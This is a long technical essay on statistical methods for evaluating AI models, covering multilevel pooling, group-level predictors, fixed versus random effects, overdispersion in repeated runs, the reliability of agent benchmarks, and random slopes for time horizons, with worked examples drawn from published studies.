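| Developers | Earlier results and computing budgets | Yes |

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined how much a model's developer matters to its score. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They regressed each model's MMLU-Pro score on its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it), its developer and one of three release periods. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the scores are in log-odds after a correction for guessing.

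At the compute level where the regression predicts a score of 30% for a small developer's model from the first period, it predicts 36% for a DeepSeek model and 64% for a Microsoft model from the same period. With the same compute, it predicts about 46% for a small developer's model from either of the later periods. Both developer and date therefore help predict a model's score, and an evaluator who treats these models as exchangeable ignores that information.

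How much a date adds depends on what else is in the statistical model. The coefficients for the second and third periods are almost the same, so once compute and developer are known, it makes no visible difference which of those two periods an AI model comes from. Without compute, the date would matter more because it would partly act as a proxy for compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold for the best-scoring models over the full period.

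Developers' names also leave much of the variation in scores unexplained. Across all 809 models, developers account for about 14% of the variation, compute for 32%, and differences that the regression cannot explain for 47%. Even among models from the ten main developers, after allowing for developer, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.5 in log-odds. The ten developers' estimated effects have a standard deviation of only 0.36, and part of that is estimation error. The developer's name is worth using, but it can't replace testing a new model, which could easily score 38% or 62% when the regression predicts 50%.

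### A new model among older ones

Suppose that a set of older models averages 40% on some benchmark and that their true scores have a standard deviation τ of 0.15. A new model answers 16 of 20 questions correctly, a score of 80%. With the sampling variance calculated from the common mean, s² = 0.24/20 = 0.012, the weight on the new model's own score is 0.0225/0.0345 = 0.65 and the estimate is

0.40 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.66.

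This is the right answer for someone who knows nothing about the new model except its score. Now suppose the evaluator also knows the release dates. The older models came out evenly over two years, and their true scores rose by 2 percentage points a month, with a scatter of 5 points around that trend. The trend alone gives the older models' true scores a standard deviation of about 14 points, so release date explains most of the variation between models that had seemed unexplained.

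The new model appeared five and a half months after the last of the others, and the trend predicts 75% for that date. Only the scatter around the trend is still unexplained, so τ is now 0.05.

| | Pooling towards the old average | Pooling towards the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| τ | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sampling variance s² | 0.0120 | 0.0094 |
| Weight on the model's own score | 0.65 | 0.21 |
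| Estimate | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The second analysis gives the model's own score much less weight, but its estimate is closer to that score because the target it pools toward is closer. This estimate is also more precise.

Pooling all the models towards one mean, ignoring their dates, makes the estimates too low for the newest models and too high for the oldest. If every model had taken only 20 questions, the shrunken scores would rise by about 1.3 points a month instead of 2. An evaluator who plotted these estimates over time would conclude that progress was about a third slower than it was.

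Release date is a group-level predictor here, with each model as a group. Written out, the model replaces the common mean μ with a prediction for each group,

θⱼ ~ Normal(α + βzⱼ, τ²),

where zⱼ is the known property. The assumption that remains is conditional exchangeability: once the prediction is subtracted, nothing known separates one group's remainder from another's. Kempthorne's records can enter a model of schools in the same way, as a predictor. Categories work too. Bernardo would not treat all the patients in a drug trial as exchangeable if they differed in dose, sex and ethnic group, but often would within each combination of the three. An evaluator can likewise give base models and chat models separate means.

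A multilevel model has a term for every group, but it still needs predictors that describe the known differences between groups. Gelman makes this point in *The importance of group level predictors in multilevel models* (2023). When he estimates opinion in the 50 states from national polls, he includes each state's region and its Republican vote share at the previous election. Without them, the model pulls small states towards the national mean, which he calls a mistake. A state's own term can't prevent this, because it is close to zero when the state has little data.

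A predictor can also mislead. If the new model had answered only 11 of 20 questions correctly, pooling towards the old average would have given 50%, and pooling towards the trend would have given 71%. The second estimate is 16 points above the observed score. Most of the evidence for it comes from other models, so it depends on the trend having continued and would be a bad estimate if progress on the benchmark had stalled. New models always lie at or beyond the end of the data, where a trend is least certain. An analyst can account for some of this uncertainty by adding the variance of the prediction to τ². With a standard error of 0.05 for the prediction, the weight on the model's actual score of 80% would rise from 0.21 to 0.35, and the estimate would be 77%. That still assumes the trend has the right shape. A straight line that gains 2 points a month would pass 100% about a year later,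 whereas a trend fitted in log-odds would stay below 100%.

A multilevel model cannot include every known difference between groups, but it should include those that would noticeably change the evaluator's expectations. One check is to plot the estimated group effects against each property the multilevel model leaves out. If AI models with open weights have mostly positive effects and the others have mostly negative ones, the groups are not conditionally exchangeable. The plot cannot show unrecorded differences, such as a hidden subpopulation.

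### When a predictor goes with the group

Release date has one value for each model. Other predictors vary within groups, and they can break exchangeability less visibly. Suppose the groups are now developers, each with several models, and the evaluator wants to know how scores depend on training compute. A random-intercept model for model i from developer j is

yᵢⱼ = α + βxᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ, with uⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²),

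where y is the score in log-odds, x is the logarithm of compute to base 10, u is the developer's own level and e is the remaining variation between its models, with variance σ².

Now suppose that developers who train larger models also have better data. Then a developer's average compute, x̄ⱼ, helps predict its level uⱼ, but the model gives every uⱼ the same distribution, centred on zero, whatever x̄ⱼ is. As with the release dates, the model omits a known property of the group that predicts its value. The omission is easier to miss here because compute is already in the equation.

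The result is a biased slope. There are two slopes in such data. The within-group slope, β_W, compares models from the same developer, whose data are equally good. The between-group slope, β_B, compares the averages of different developers, so it includes the advantage of better data. A model with one β has to compromise. If each developer has n models, the random-intercept estimate is, on average,

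(Wβ_W + Bβ_B)/(W + B),

where W = Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²/σ² and B = nΣ(x̄ⱼ − x̄)²/(σ² + nτ²), with x̄ the average over all developers. W and B measure how much information the data hold about each slope. As an estimate of the within-group slope, the compromise is off by (β_B − β_W) × B/(W + B).

For example, suppose the within-group slope is 0.8 and the between-group slope is 1.2. Each developer has five models, with σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.4. Compute has a standard deviation of 0.5 within developers and 1 across developer averages.

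| Method | Slope for tenfold compute | Predicted score, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison within developers | 0.8 | 69% |
| Random intercepts | 1.0 | 73% |
| Complete pooling | 1.1 | 75% |
| Comparison between developers | 1.2 | 77% |

A developer that multiplies its compute by ten and changes nothing else should expect a score of 69%. The random-intercept model predicts 73%, because its estimate of the effect of compute includes some of the benefit of better data. With 50 models per developer, the estimated slope would be about 0.84 and the bias would nearly disappear. The bias is largest when there are few models per developer, which is also when partial pooling is expected to help most.

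The example of larger developers having better data is hypothetical, and the real pattern may be the opposite. Mertens and colleagues found that developers with larger models tended to get less out of the same amount of compute, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. If that pattern is real, a random-intercept model would understate the effect of compute.

Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, proposed the standard repair, which is to add each group's average of the predictor as a group-level predictor:

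yᵢⱼ = α + β_W xᵢⱼ + γx̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

The new term absorbs the part of uⱼ that goes with average compute, so the first slope can settle at its within-group value. The coefficient γ is the difference between the two slopes, here 0.4. An equivalent version makes both slopes visible:

yᵢⱼ = α + β_W(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + β_B x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

To predict the score of an established developer's next model, an evaluator needs the developer's own level and the within-group slope. For the first model from an unknown company, the evaluator can infer data quality only from compute, so the between-group slope gives the better prediction.

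Bafumi and Gelman (2006), in *Fitting Multilevel Models When Predictors and Group Effects Correlate*, tested the repair on simulated data. They generated 100 observations in four groups of 25, with a different level for each group, and repeated the analysis 1,000 times under each of three conditions. When the predictor was unrelated to the group levels, the random-intercept model performed well. When the predictor was related to the group levels, the ratio of the slope to its standard error was too large, which would lead researchers to report too many effects that do not exist. After they added the predictor's group averages to the model, the distribution of the ratio looked almost the same as in the first condition. The simulation covers only one simple design, but the algebra for linear models supports the same conclusion more generally.

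### Fixed effects or random effects?

Many economists avoid the problem by not pooling the group levels. They give each group its own free parameter, called a fixed effect, and estimate the slope only from differences within groups. Lee explains in *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models* that this is the "within" estimator, and that treating the levels as random draws leads to a different estimator that also uses differences between groups.

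The argument for fixed effects is strong. They compare each developer's models only with each other, so anything constant about the developer, measured or not, cancels out. A developer's better data, better engineers or larger budget can't bias the slope if they stay the same from one model to the next. The analyst also doesn't have to assume that the developers are exchangeable or that their levels are normally distributed.

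The drawback of fixed effects for developers is that they cancel out everything constant about a developer, including things an evaluator may want to study. If each developer publishes the weights of all its models or of none, fixed effects make it impossible to estimate whether open developers lag behind. They also give no prediction for a developer that is not yet in the data. The estimated levels can also be very noisy. Mertens and colleagues used fixed effects for ten main developers. The standard errors are between 0.07 and 0.28 for seven of them, but around 0.7 for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is twice the standard deviation of the ten estimates.

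Those three companies have only large models in the dataset, so their estimated levels depend heavily on the slope for compute, which has a standard error of 0.19. For a developer whose models use 3,000 times as much compute as the small developers' models, an error of that size moves its estimated level by about 0.7. The regression therefore provides little evidence about whether such a company is good at using compute or just has a lot of it.

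*Understanding, Choosing, and Unifying Multilevel and Fixed Effect Approaches* shows that random effects are exactly the estimates an analyst would get by shrinking these fixed effects with a penalty on large values. The penalty keeps the group terms from fully absorbing the differences between groups, so some of those differences affect the slope estimate. It also stops the model from fitting noise, which is why multilevel models usually predict new data better.

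Mundlak objected to the distinction between fixed and random effects. Once a linear random-intercept model includes the predictors' group averages, its within-group slope is identical to the fixed-effects slope. For pass-or-fail models in log-odds, the two slopes match only approximately. The model keeps the main advantage of fixed effects, and it can still estimate the effects of group-level predictors, shrink noisy group levels and make predictions for new groups. Researchers often choose between the methods with a Hausman test, which checks whether the fixed-effects and random-intercept slopes differ by more than chance would explain. But a large difference shows only that the within-group and between-group slopes are not the same, and a model with group averages already estimates both.

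Most AI evaluations are meant to estimate the groups themselves or predict new ones, so random intercepts with group averages are the better default. Fixed effects are still reasonable when only the slope matters and each group has plenty of data.

Even with this repair, the coefficient on average compute mixes the effect of compute with the effects of everything that accompanies it. It describes differences between developers but doesn't show what would happen if a small developer bought more chips. With two or three models per developer, the observed average is also only a rough measure of the developer's typical compute. Neither method removes confounding within a group. A developer's larger models are usually its later ones, which benefit from better data and newer techniques. The estimated effect of compute within a company therefore still includes some of that progress, unless the regression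 also adjusts for each model's release date.

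## What has pooling across tasks and benchmarks been shown to improve?

A multilevel model differs from a plain average in two ways. It accounts for which results belong together, such as several AI models' answers to the same question, and it shrinks noisy estimates towards a shared value. Fixed effects and clustered standard errors also account for this grouping, but they don't shrink estimates. So when a multilevel model beats a plain average, the improvement may come from accounting for the groups rather than from partial pooling.

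### Two models on four benchmarks

In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in two domains with two benchmarks each. The coding questions came from MBPP (257) and DS-1000 (1,000), and the reasoning questions from BoolQ (3,270) and RACE-H (3,498). Their statistical model works in log-odds and has three layers:

modelᵢ = μ + σ₁zᵢ

domainᵢⱼ = modelᵢ + σ₂zᵢⱼ

benchmarkᵢⱼₖ = domainᵢⱼ + σ₃zᵢⱼₖ

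Each z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. An AI model's general level varies around the overall mean μ, its level in a domain varies around its general level, and its level on a benchmark varies around its level in that domain. The number of correct answers on each benchmark is binomial.

This structure nests the benchmarks within each AI model, although both AI models took the same four benchmarks, so it has no term for a benchmark that is hard for all AI models. If Claude's DS-1000 results were missing, the multilevel model would predict them mainly from Claude's other scores, and GPT-4o's DS-1000 result would hardly affect the prediction.

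GPT-4o came out ahead on DS-1000 and BoolQ in both ordinary t-tests and the multilevel model. But Luettgau and colleagues also report that the multilevel intervals are wider than the standard errors of the raw averages. They call this "shrinkage" and argue that it prevents overconfidence.

The comparison is misleading because it sets standard errors beside 95% intervals. Even without pooling, a 95% interval is almost twice as wide as a bar of one standard error on either side of a score. A fair comparison needs unpooled 95% intervals, which can be calculated from the numbers of questions by using the midpoint of each published interval in place of the raw score.

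| Benchmark | AI model | Standard error | Ordinary 95% interval | Multilevel 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.015 | 0.34 to 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| DS-1000 | GPT-4o | 0.016 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| BoolQ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.007 | 0.75 to 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| BoolQ | GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.83 |

The intervals are identical to two decimal places, so pooling had almost no effect here, as the weight formula predicts for benchmarks with a thousand or more questions. Shrinkage usually narrows the interval for a group's own value, so it is the wrong name for wider intervals. Multilevel intervals are wider when they include a source of variation that the simpler formula leaves out.

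Pooling would matter more on small benchmarks, where the priors also become important. Each of the three standard deviations has a prior that puts 95% of its probability below 0.2. A typical value of 0.1 in log-odds is only 2.5 percentage points near a pass rate of 50%, whereas Claude's scores on DS-1000 and BoolQ are 1.7 apart in log-odds. Thousands of answers can override such a prior, but with 20 questions per benchmark and σ₃ at 0.1, a benchmark's own score would get a weight of about 0.05, and its estimate would be almost the same as the domain's. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, so anyone who uses it there should choose wider priors.

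Their rule for comparing AI models can also mislead. It treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. Suppose one model passes 6 of 10 questions and another passes 140 of 200. With a uniform prior, the first interval runs from 0.31 to 0.83 and contains the second, which runs from 0.63 to 0.76. The models would count as equivalent under this rule, though the first could be 30 points worse. Showing that two models are equivalent requires a narrow interval for the difference between them.

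### Steadier estimates from little data

A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples individual questions, a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole groups, and multilevel Bayesian models. It applies them to question-and-answer benchmarks and to an agent benchmark, where it also varies the amount of data.

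On the agent benchmark, the multilevel models gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates of how much extra reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. The cluster bootstrap also accounts for the groups, so this improvement probably comes from shrinkage and the priors.

A stable estimate can still be inaccurate, however. If a smaller sample moves a group's raw estimate by 8 points, a pooled estimate that gives the raw estimate a weight of 0.25 moves by only 2 points, even if the shared value is a poor guide to that group. Fogliato and colleagues tested accuracy more directly and found that shrinkage usually reduced squared error for topics within a benchmark.

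The follow-up also finds that methods that ignore the groups give biased estimates of performance, which can make two AI models look different when they are not. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the multilevel models' estimates were less biased. But an average over all answers is biased only if the evaluator wants the benchmarks to count equally, and in that case the evaluator can average the benchmarks' separate scores without pooling.

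### 22 models on three benchmarks

NIST used simulated data and results from 22 language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. Its mixed models are multilevel models for right-or-wrong answers that include a random intercept for each question's difficulty.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, compares three estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The plain average gave the widest 95% intervals, an average over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. All three gave similar scores, so the mixed model improved precision, with little sign that shrinkage moved the AI models' scores.

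The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. A mixed model typically assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, and its narrower intervals can be trusted only if they roughly do. NIST limits its claim to well-specified models, and points out that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. Narrower intervals also don't make a benchmark's questions more representative of the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that two AI models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on that wider population.

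The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, and the models answered the same table question more consistently across attempts. These differences go together because an 83% pass rate fixes the total variance per attempt at 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, so more variance between questions leaves less between attempts at the same question. An evaluator should therefore spend a larger share of the budget on new questions for the table task, and can gain more from repeated attempts on the logic task.

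Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were harder for these models than physics or biology questions, so an analyst who knows the subjects should not treat the questions as exchangeable and should include subject as a predictor. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Leaving those labels out would do little harm, even though they look like information that would break exchangeability.

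### A model with the wrong groups

The benefit of a multilevel model depends on which groups it includes. When Mandujano Reyes used a mixed model with terms only for subjects, the standard error of the difference between two AI models was 0.0157. This was hardly better than the standard error of about 0.016 from treating the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions.

The subject terms did little to reduce the standard error because every AI model was tested on the same mix of subjects. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 0.0130, about the same reduction as adding 46% more questions. A simple paired test, which takes the difference between the two models on each question, gave a standard error of 0.0128.

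None of this gain required shrinking the AI models' scores. Mandujano Reyes gave each AI model a fixed effect and used random intercepts only for the subjects and questions. The paired test has no random intercepts and did just as well.

Correct grouping did not settle the ranking either. Of the 15 pairs among six AI models, five differed significantly in paired tests, three still did after a correction for multiple comparisons, and two did in the corrected mixed model. The third pair's p-value in the mixed model was 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033. In a simulation with no real differences between four AI models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

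He also saw the software fail with no obvious warning in the estimates. In an early simulation with weakly clustered pass-or-fail data, a random-intercept model estimated both variance components as zero, which implies no clustering, even though the simulated data had some. A zero estimate can mean that the groups are alike or that the data are too weak to show how they differ.

### Runs that vary more than they should

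Repeated attempts at a task also form a group. If an AI model passes a task with probability p on every attempt and the attempts are independent, the number of passes in K attempts has a variance of Kp(1 − p). Results often vary more than this around the rate a statistical model predicts, which is called overdispersion.

A common way to predict the rate is the Rasch model,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b,

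where θ is the AI model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. It assumes that a task is equally hard for every AI model apart from their difference in ability. In practice, an agent may always fail one task of moderate difficulty because it cannot open a certain file type, and always pass another because it knows the software.

A beta-binomial version lets each combination of AI model and task have its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the prediction. With κ as the concentration of that distribution, the variance becomes

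Kp(1 − p)(1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1)).

Suppose the predicted rate is 0.5, κ is 1 and the agent makes ten attempts. The binomial model gives a 0.2% chance that all ten attempts have the same result, while the beta-binomial model gives 35%. The beta-binomial variance is 5.5 times as large, so ten attempts at one task provide as much information about the agent's general ability as 1.8 attempts at different tasks.

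Buran and Čadek found that the beta-binomial version fitted much better than the binomial one on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The agents' rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. This underestimate matters when evaluators compare two agents with similar scores, but not when they only want a rough order.

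*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities. Its beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial one on a logarithmic measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 21. Letting some vulnerabilities distinguish more sharply between strong and weak systems improved the binomial model by only 45 points and did not improve the beta-binomial model.

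Luettgau and colleagues found the same pattern in 11,650 attempts by four AI models at the 165 tasks of the GAIA benchmark. On most tasks, the models passed or failed every time. The beta-binomial version predicted the data better than the binomial version. Both versions had one term per task, shared by all four models, so only the beta-binomial version could represent a task that one model always passes and another always fails.

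The intervals are wider because the analysis accounts for the grouping of attempts by task, and they would need to be wider even without shrinkage. If the extra variation arises because different AI models are good at different tasks, it adds uncertainty about generalized accuracy but not about benchmark accuracy. If it arises because all the attempts on one day shared a faulty server, benchmark accuracy is also less certain than it looks. One batch of attempts isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, so an evaluator would have to repeat the whole batch under fresh conditions.

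### Nine agent benchmarks in one model

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the largest of these collections, 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs cover 1,117 tasks in nine benchmarks, 13 scaffolds and 54 AI models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. Only nine models took every benchmark.

Their multilevel model describes the log-odds that a run succeeds as a sum of random intercepts. Each benchmark, task, AI model and scaffold has its own intercept, and so do combinations of these. For instance, the intercept for a combination of benchmark and AI model represents an advantage that the AI model has on all of that benchmark's tasks but not on other benchmarks. Dividing the variation among these terms is called a variance decomposition.

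The decomposition allows the authors to calculate a reliability coefficient. This is the share of the variance in AI models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between them, as opposed to the particular tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. If every AI model takes n_i tasks from each of n_b benchmarks through each of n_a scaffolds, the reliability is

R = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_BM/n_b + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_BMA/(n_b n_a) + σ²_IM/(n_b n_i) + (π²/3)/(n_b n_i n_a)).

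The letters M, B, A and I stand for AI models, benchmarks, scaffolds (the "agent" software) and individual tasks. The term π²/3 is the variance, on the log-odds scale, of the chance element in a single pass-or-fail result. The formula leaves out the difficulty of a benchmark or task because it affects every AI model equally and cannot change their order.

The formula has the same form as the weight τ²/(τ² + s²) in the random-intercept model. σ_M corresponds to τ, the between-group standard deviation, and the other terms in the denominator are error. A reliability of 0.44 therefore means the best estimate of an AI model's lasting level moves more than halfway from its own average towards the mean of all models.

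With the paper's central estimates, one scaffold and a budget of 450 tasks, the calculation looks like this:

| Source of variation between AI models | Standard deviation | Variance, 450 tasks from one benchmark | Variance, 50 tasks from each of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.78 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| Model's advantage on a benchmark | 0.52 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| Model's fit with a scaffold | 0.36 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
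| Model's fit with a scaffold on a benchmark | 0.55 | 0.303 | 0.034 |
| Model's advantage on a task, and chance | 0.88 and 1.81 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| **Reliability** | | **0.46** | **0.75** |

Hardy and colleagues report projected reliabilities of about 0.44 and 0.75. These differ slightly from the table because the team calculates the reliability for each posterior draw and then takes the median. If levels and errors follow bell curves, scores with a reliability of 0.44 rank two randomly chosen AI models correctly about 73% of the time, and scores with a reliability of 0.75 about 83%.

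This improvement comes from a different test design, not from shrinkage. An evaluator who took a plain average of log-odds levels across nine benchmarks would get the same improvement. The multilevel model contributes estimates of the variances, which the evaluator can use to tell in advance that a broader test would be better.

### Why more tasks are not enough

Suppose a developer has trained an AI model extensively on repairing software, so the model has an advantage on every task in a software-repair benchmark. An evaluator who adds more of those tasks will measure the advantage more precisely but won't average it out. The evaluator can do that only by adding other benchmarks, on which the model has different advantages and disadvantages.

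The formula divides the variation between tasks by n_i, but it does not divide σ²_BM by n_i. In the example, going from 50 to 450 tasks on one benchmark raises the reliability from 0.44 to 0.46, and adding more tasks would never raise it to 0.47. Under this formula, spreading a fixed budget over more benchmarks always raises reliability if AI models have any benchmark-specific advantages.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem with prompts and with AI judges that grade answers. When an analysis ignores the choice of prompt and judge, its intervals contain the true value less often as questions are added, because they narrow around an estimate that is still off. In a safety test where three AI judges graded 141 responses, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true value 80% of the time, compared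 with 93% after the missing sources of variation were included. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the ordinary standard error was 57% too small. That figure includes variation from the choice of AI model as well as the prompt, so it overstates the problem for someone evaluating one particular model.

Here too, which variance counts as error depends on the evaluator's question. If the evaluator wants to rank AI models at software repair, a lasting advantage in software repair is part of the answer, so σ²_BM belongs in the numerator. Moving it there raises the reliability of the single benchmark from 0.46 to 0.67, and fixing the scaffold as well raises it to 0.99. Pooling nine benchmarks would answer this question less well, because the average would include customer service and web browsing.

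Running only a sample of tasks from each benchmark can save money. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of the full nine-benchmark evaluation at more than $47,000 and estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, with a reliability of about 0.71. They also drew random subsets of tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the ranking of AI models had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all tasks, and the same model came first 83% of the time. But the full ranking has its own errors from scaffolds and benchmarks, and the subsets share them.

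The size of the gain from nine benchmarks is uncertain because the 95% interval for the standard deviation of benchmark-specific advantages is wide, from 0.12 to 0.80. With the other values held fixed, reliability would increase from 0.57 to 0.78 at the lower limit and from 0.36 to 0.71 at the upper limit.

A bigger doubt is whether the benchmarks are exchangeable. The formula treats them as draws from one population with the same variances, but they differ greatly in how well they separate AI models. When each benchmark is analysed separately, reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests web browsing, to 0.84 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. When Hardy and colleagues left out CORE-Bench Hard, the projected reliability of the remaining benchmarks stayed below about 0.67. The projected 0.75 therefore depends heavily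 on one benchmark, and adding a tenth that resembled Online-Mind2Web could raise reliability less than the formula predicts.

### Agreement with outside benchmarks

Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks AI models, but not whether the ranking holds on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues therefore compared two rankings with four benchmarks outside the nine. One ranked AI models by their plain average scores, and the other by their lasting levels as estimated by the multilevel model. For the outside versions of SWE-bench and τ-bench, they first removed the related benchmark from the nine and re-estimated both rankings.

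The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of AI models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is unrelated to the between-group standard deviation, which is also written τ.

| Outside benchmark | AI models | Plain average | Multilevel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
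| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Mean | | 0.463 | 0.789 |

The multilevel estimate agreed better with all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons are very small. On τ²-bench, six AI models make 15 pairs, so the increase from 0.333 to 0.867 means that 14 pairs were in the right order instead of 10. On BFCL and Terminal-Bench, the improvement was three pairs out of 21. All four bootstrap intervals for the improvement included zero, although leaving out any single AI model never reversed the direction of the improvement.

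The mean across benchmarks also gives the six AI models on τ²-bench as much weight as the 20 on SWE-bench Verified. In a combined analysis of 52 results, with random effects for benchmarks and leaderboards, agreement rose from 0.430 to 0.632. This gain of 0.20 is a better estimate of the improvement than the mean, but the 52 results include the same AI models several times, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent results would.

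It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from shrinkage. Most AI models were run on only some of the nine benchmarks, and benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2.45 in log-odds compared with 0.78 for AI models' lasting levels. A plain average can therefore rank a good AI model low because it was run on hard benchmarks. Any regression with terms for benchmarks and scaffolds would correct for this, with or without pooling. Shrinkage could also have changed the order, since some AI models have far more runs than others and so their scores are shrunk less. A fixed-effects regression on the same runs would be a more informative comparison than the plain average, because any remaining advantage for the multilevel estimate would then come from partial pooling.

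## When should a slope be allowed to vary between models or groups?

A random-intercept model lets groups differ in level but gives every group the same response to a predictor. If the groups are AI models and the predictor is task length, one model can be better than another, but doubling the task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount for both. A random slope removes that restriction:

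logit(p) = (α + aⱼ) + (β + bⱼ)x.

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of success, α and β are the average intercept and slope, and aⱼ and bⱼ are group j's departures from them. The pair (aⱼ, bⱼ) comes from a joint normal distribution with standard deviations τ_a and τ_b and correlation ρ.

Slopes shrink much as levels do. Ignoring the correlation, the weight on a group's own slope is τ_b²/(τ_b² + s_b²), where s_b is the standard error of that slope. In a linear model s_b² = σ²/Σ(x − x̄)², so the slope's precision depends on both the number and the spread of the group's x values.

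Suppose a developer has five AI models whose sizes, in powers of ten, have a standard deviation of 0.5, and whose scores scatter around the developer's own line with σ = 0.5. The standard error of that line's slope is 0.45. If τ_b is 0.2, the slope gets a weight of only 0.17. To raise the weight to a half, the evaluator would need 25 models with the same spread of sizes, or five models with a little more than twice the spread.

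### The correlation depends on where x is zero

The correlation ρ between levels and slopes lets a group's level inform the estimate of its slope. A group whose level is one standard deviation above average has an expected slope ρτ_b above average. This helps when the group has too few x values to estimate its slope well from its own data.

But the intercept is the level at x = 0, so the correlation depends on where the analyst puts zero. Moving zero by c changes each group's departure from aⱼ to aⱼ + cbⱼ and leaves bⱼ alone. For example, let x be the natural logarithm of task length. Suppose that on one-hour tasks the AI models' levels have a standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds, that their slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the two are unrelated. The same models then give these results:

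| Task length at x = 0 | Standard deviation of levels | Correlation with slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.29 | −0.63 |
| 1 hour | 1.00 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 1.08 | 0.38 |

The slopes are negative because longer tasks are harder. If two models are equally good at one-hour tasks, the one with the steeper slope must be better at one-minute tasks. This produces the negative correlation in the first row.

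If the statistical model estimates ρ freely, all three versions make the same predictions. Analysts often set ρ to zero to simplify the fit, and then the versions differ. A zero correlation means that the groups' lines are closest together at x = 0 and spread out on both sides, which may be reasonable if x = 0 represents one hour but not if it represents one minute. Centring x, which means subtracting a typical value so that zero falls in the middle of the data, makes the intercept easier to interpret and usually helps the software find a solution, but the correlation may still not be zero.

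### Singular fits

Software sometimes warns that a fit is singular, meaning that it has estimated τ_a or τ_b as zero, or ρ as exactly 1 or −1. Such a correlation would mean that a group's level determines its slope, which is rarely plausible. Usually the data contain too little information to separate the two kinds of variation, so the best-fitting value lies at the edge of the permitted range. A singular fit is weak evidence that the groups are alike, as is a zero estimate of τ in a random-intercept model.

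An analyst can respond to the warning by centring x and dropping the correlation, by adding a prior that makes extreme correlations unlikely, or by collecting more groups. Dropping the random slope also removes the warning, but it assumes that τ_b is zero even though its value is uncertain.

### One slope per AI model at METR

METR's time horizon is a good test of whether slopes should vary, because METR has published results both ways. In a research note from March 2026, METR describes a suite of about 230 tasks in 80 families. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. For model j and a task that takes a human time t, the statistical model is

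logit(p) = βⱼ(ln hⱼ − ln t),

where hⱼ is the 50% time horizon and βⱼ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits each AI model separately, so it pools neither the horizons nor the slopes.

The slope determines every horizon other than the 50% one. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives

80% horizon = hⱼ × (1/4)^(1/βⱼ).

With a 50% horizon of 4 hours, the 80% horizon is 60 minutes if the slope is 1 and about 24 minutes if it is 0.6. An evaluator who wants to know which tasks a model can do fairly reliably needs a good estimate of the slope.

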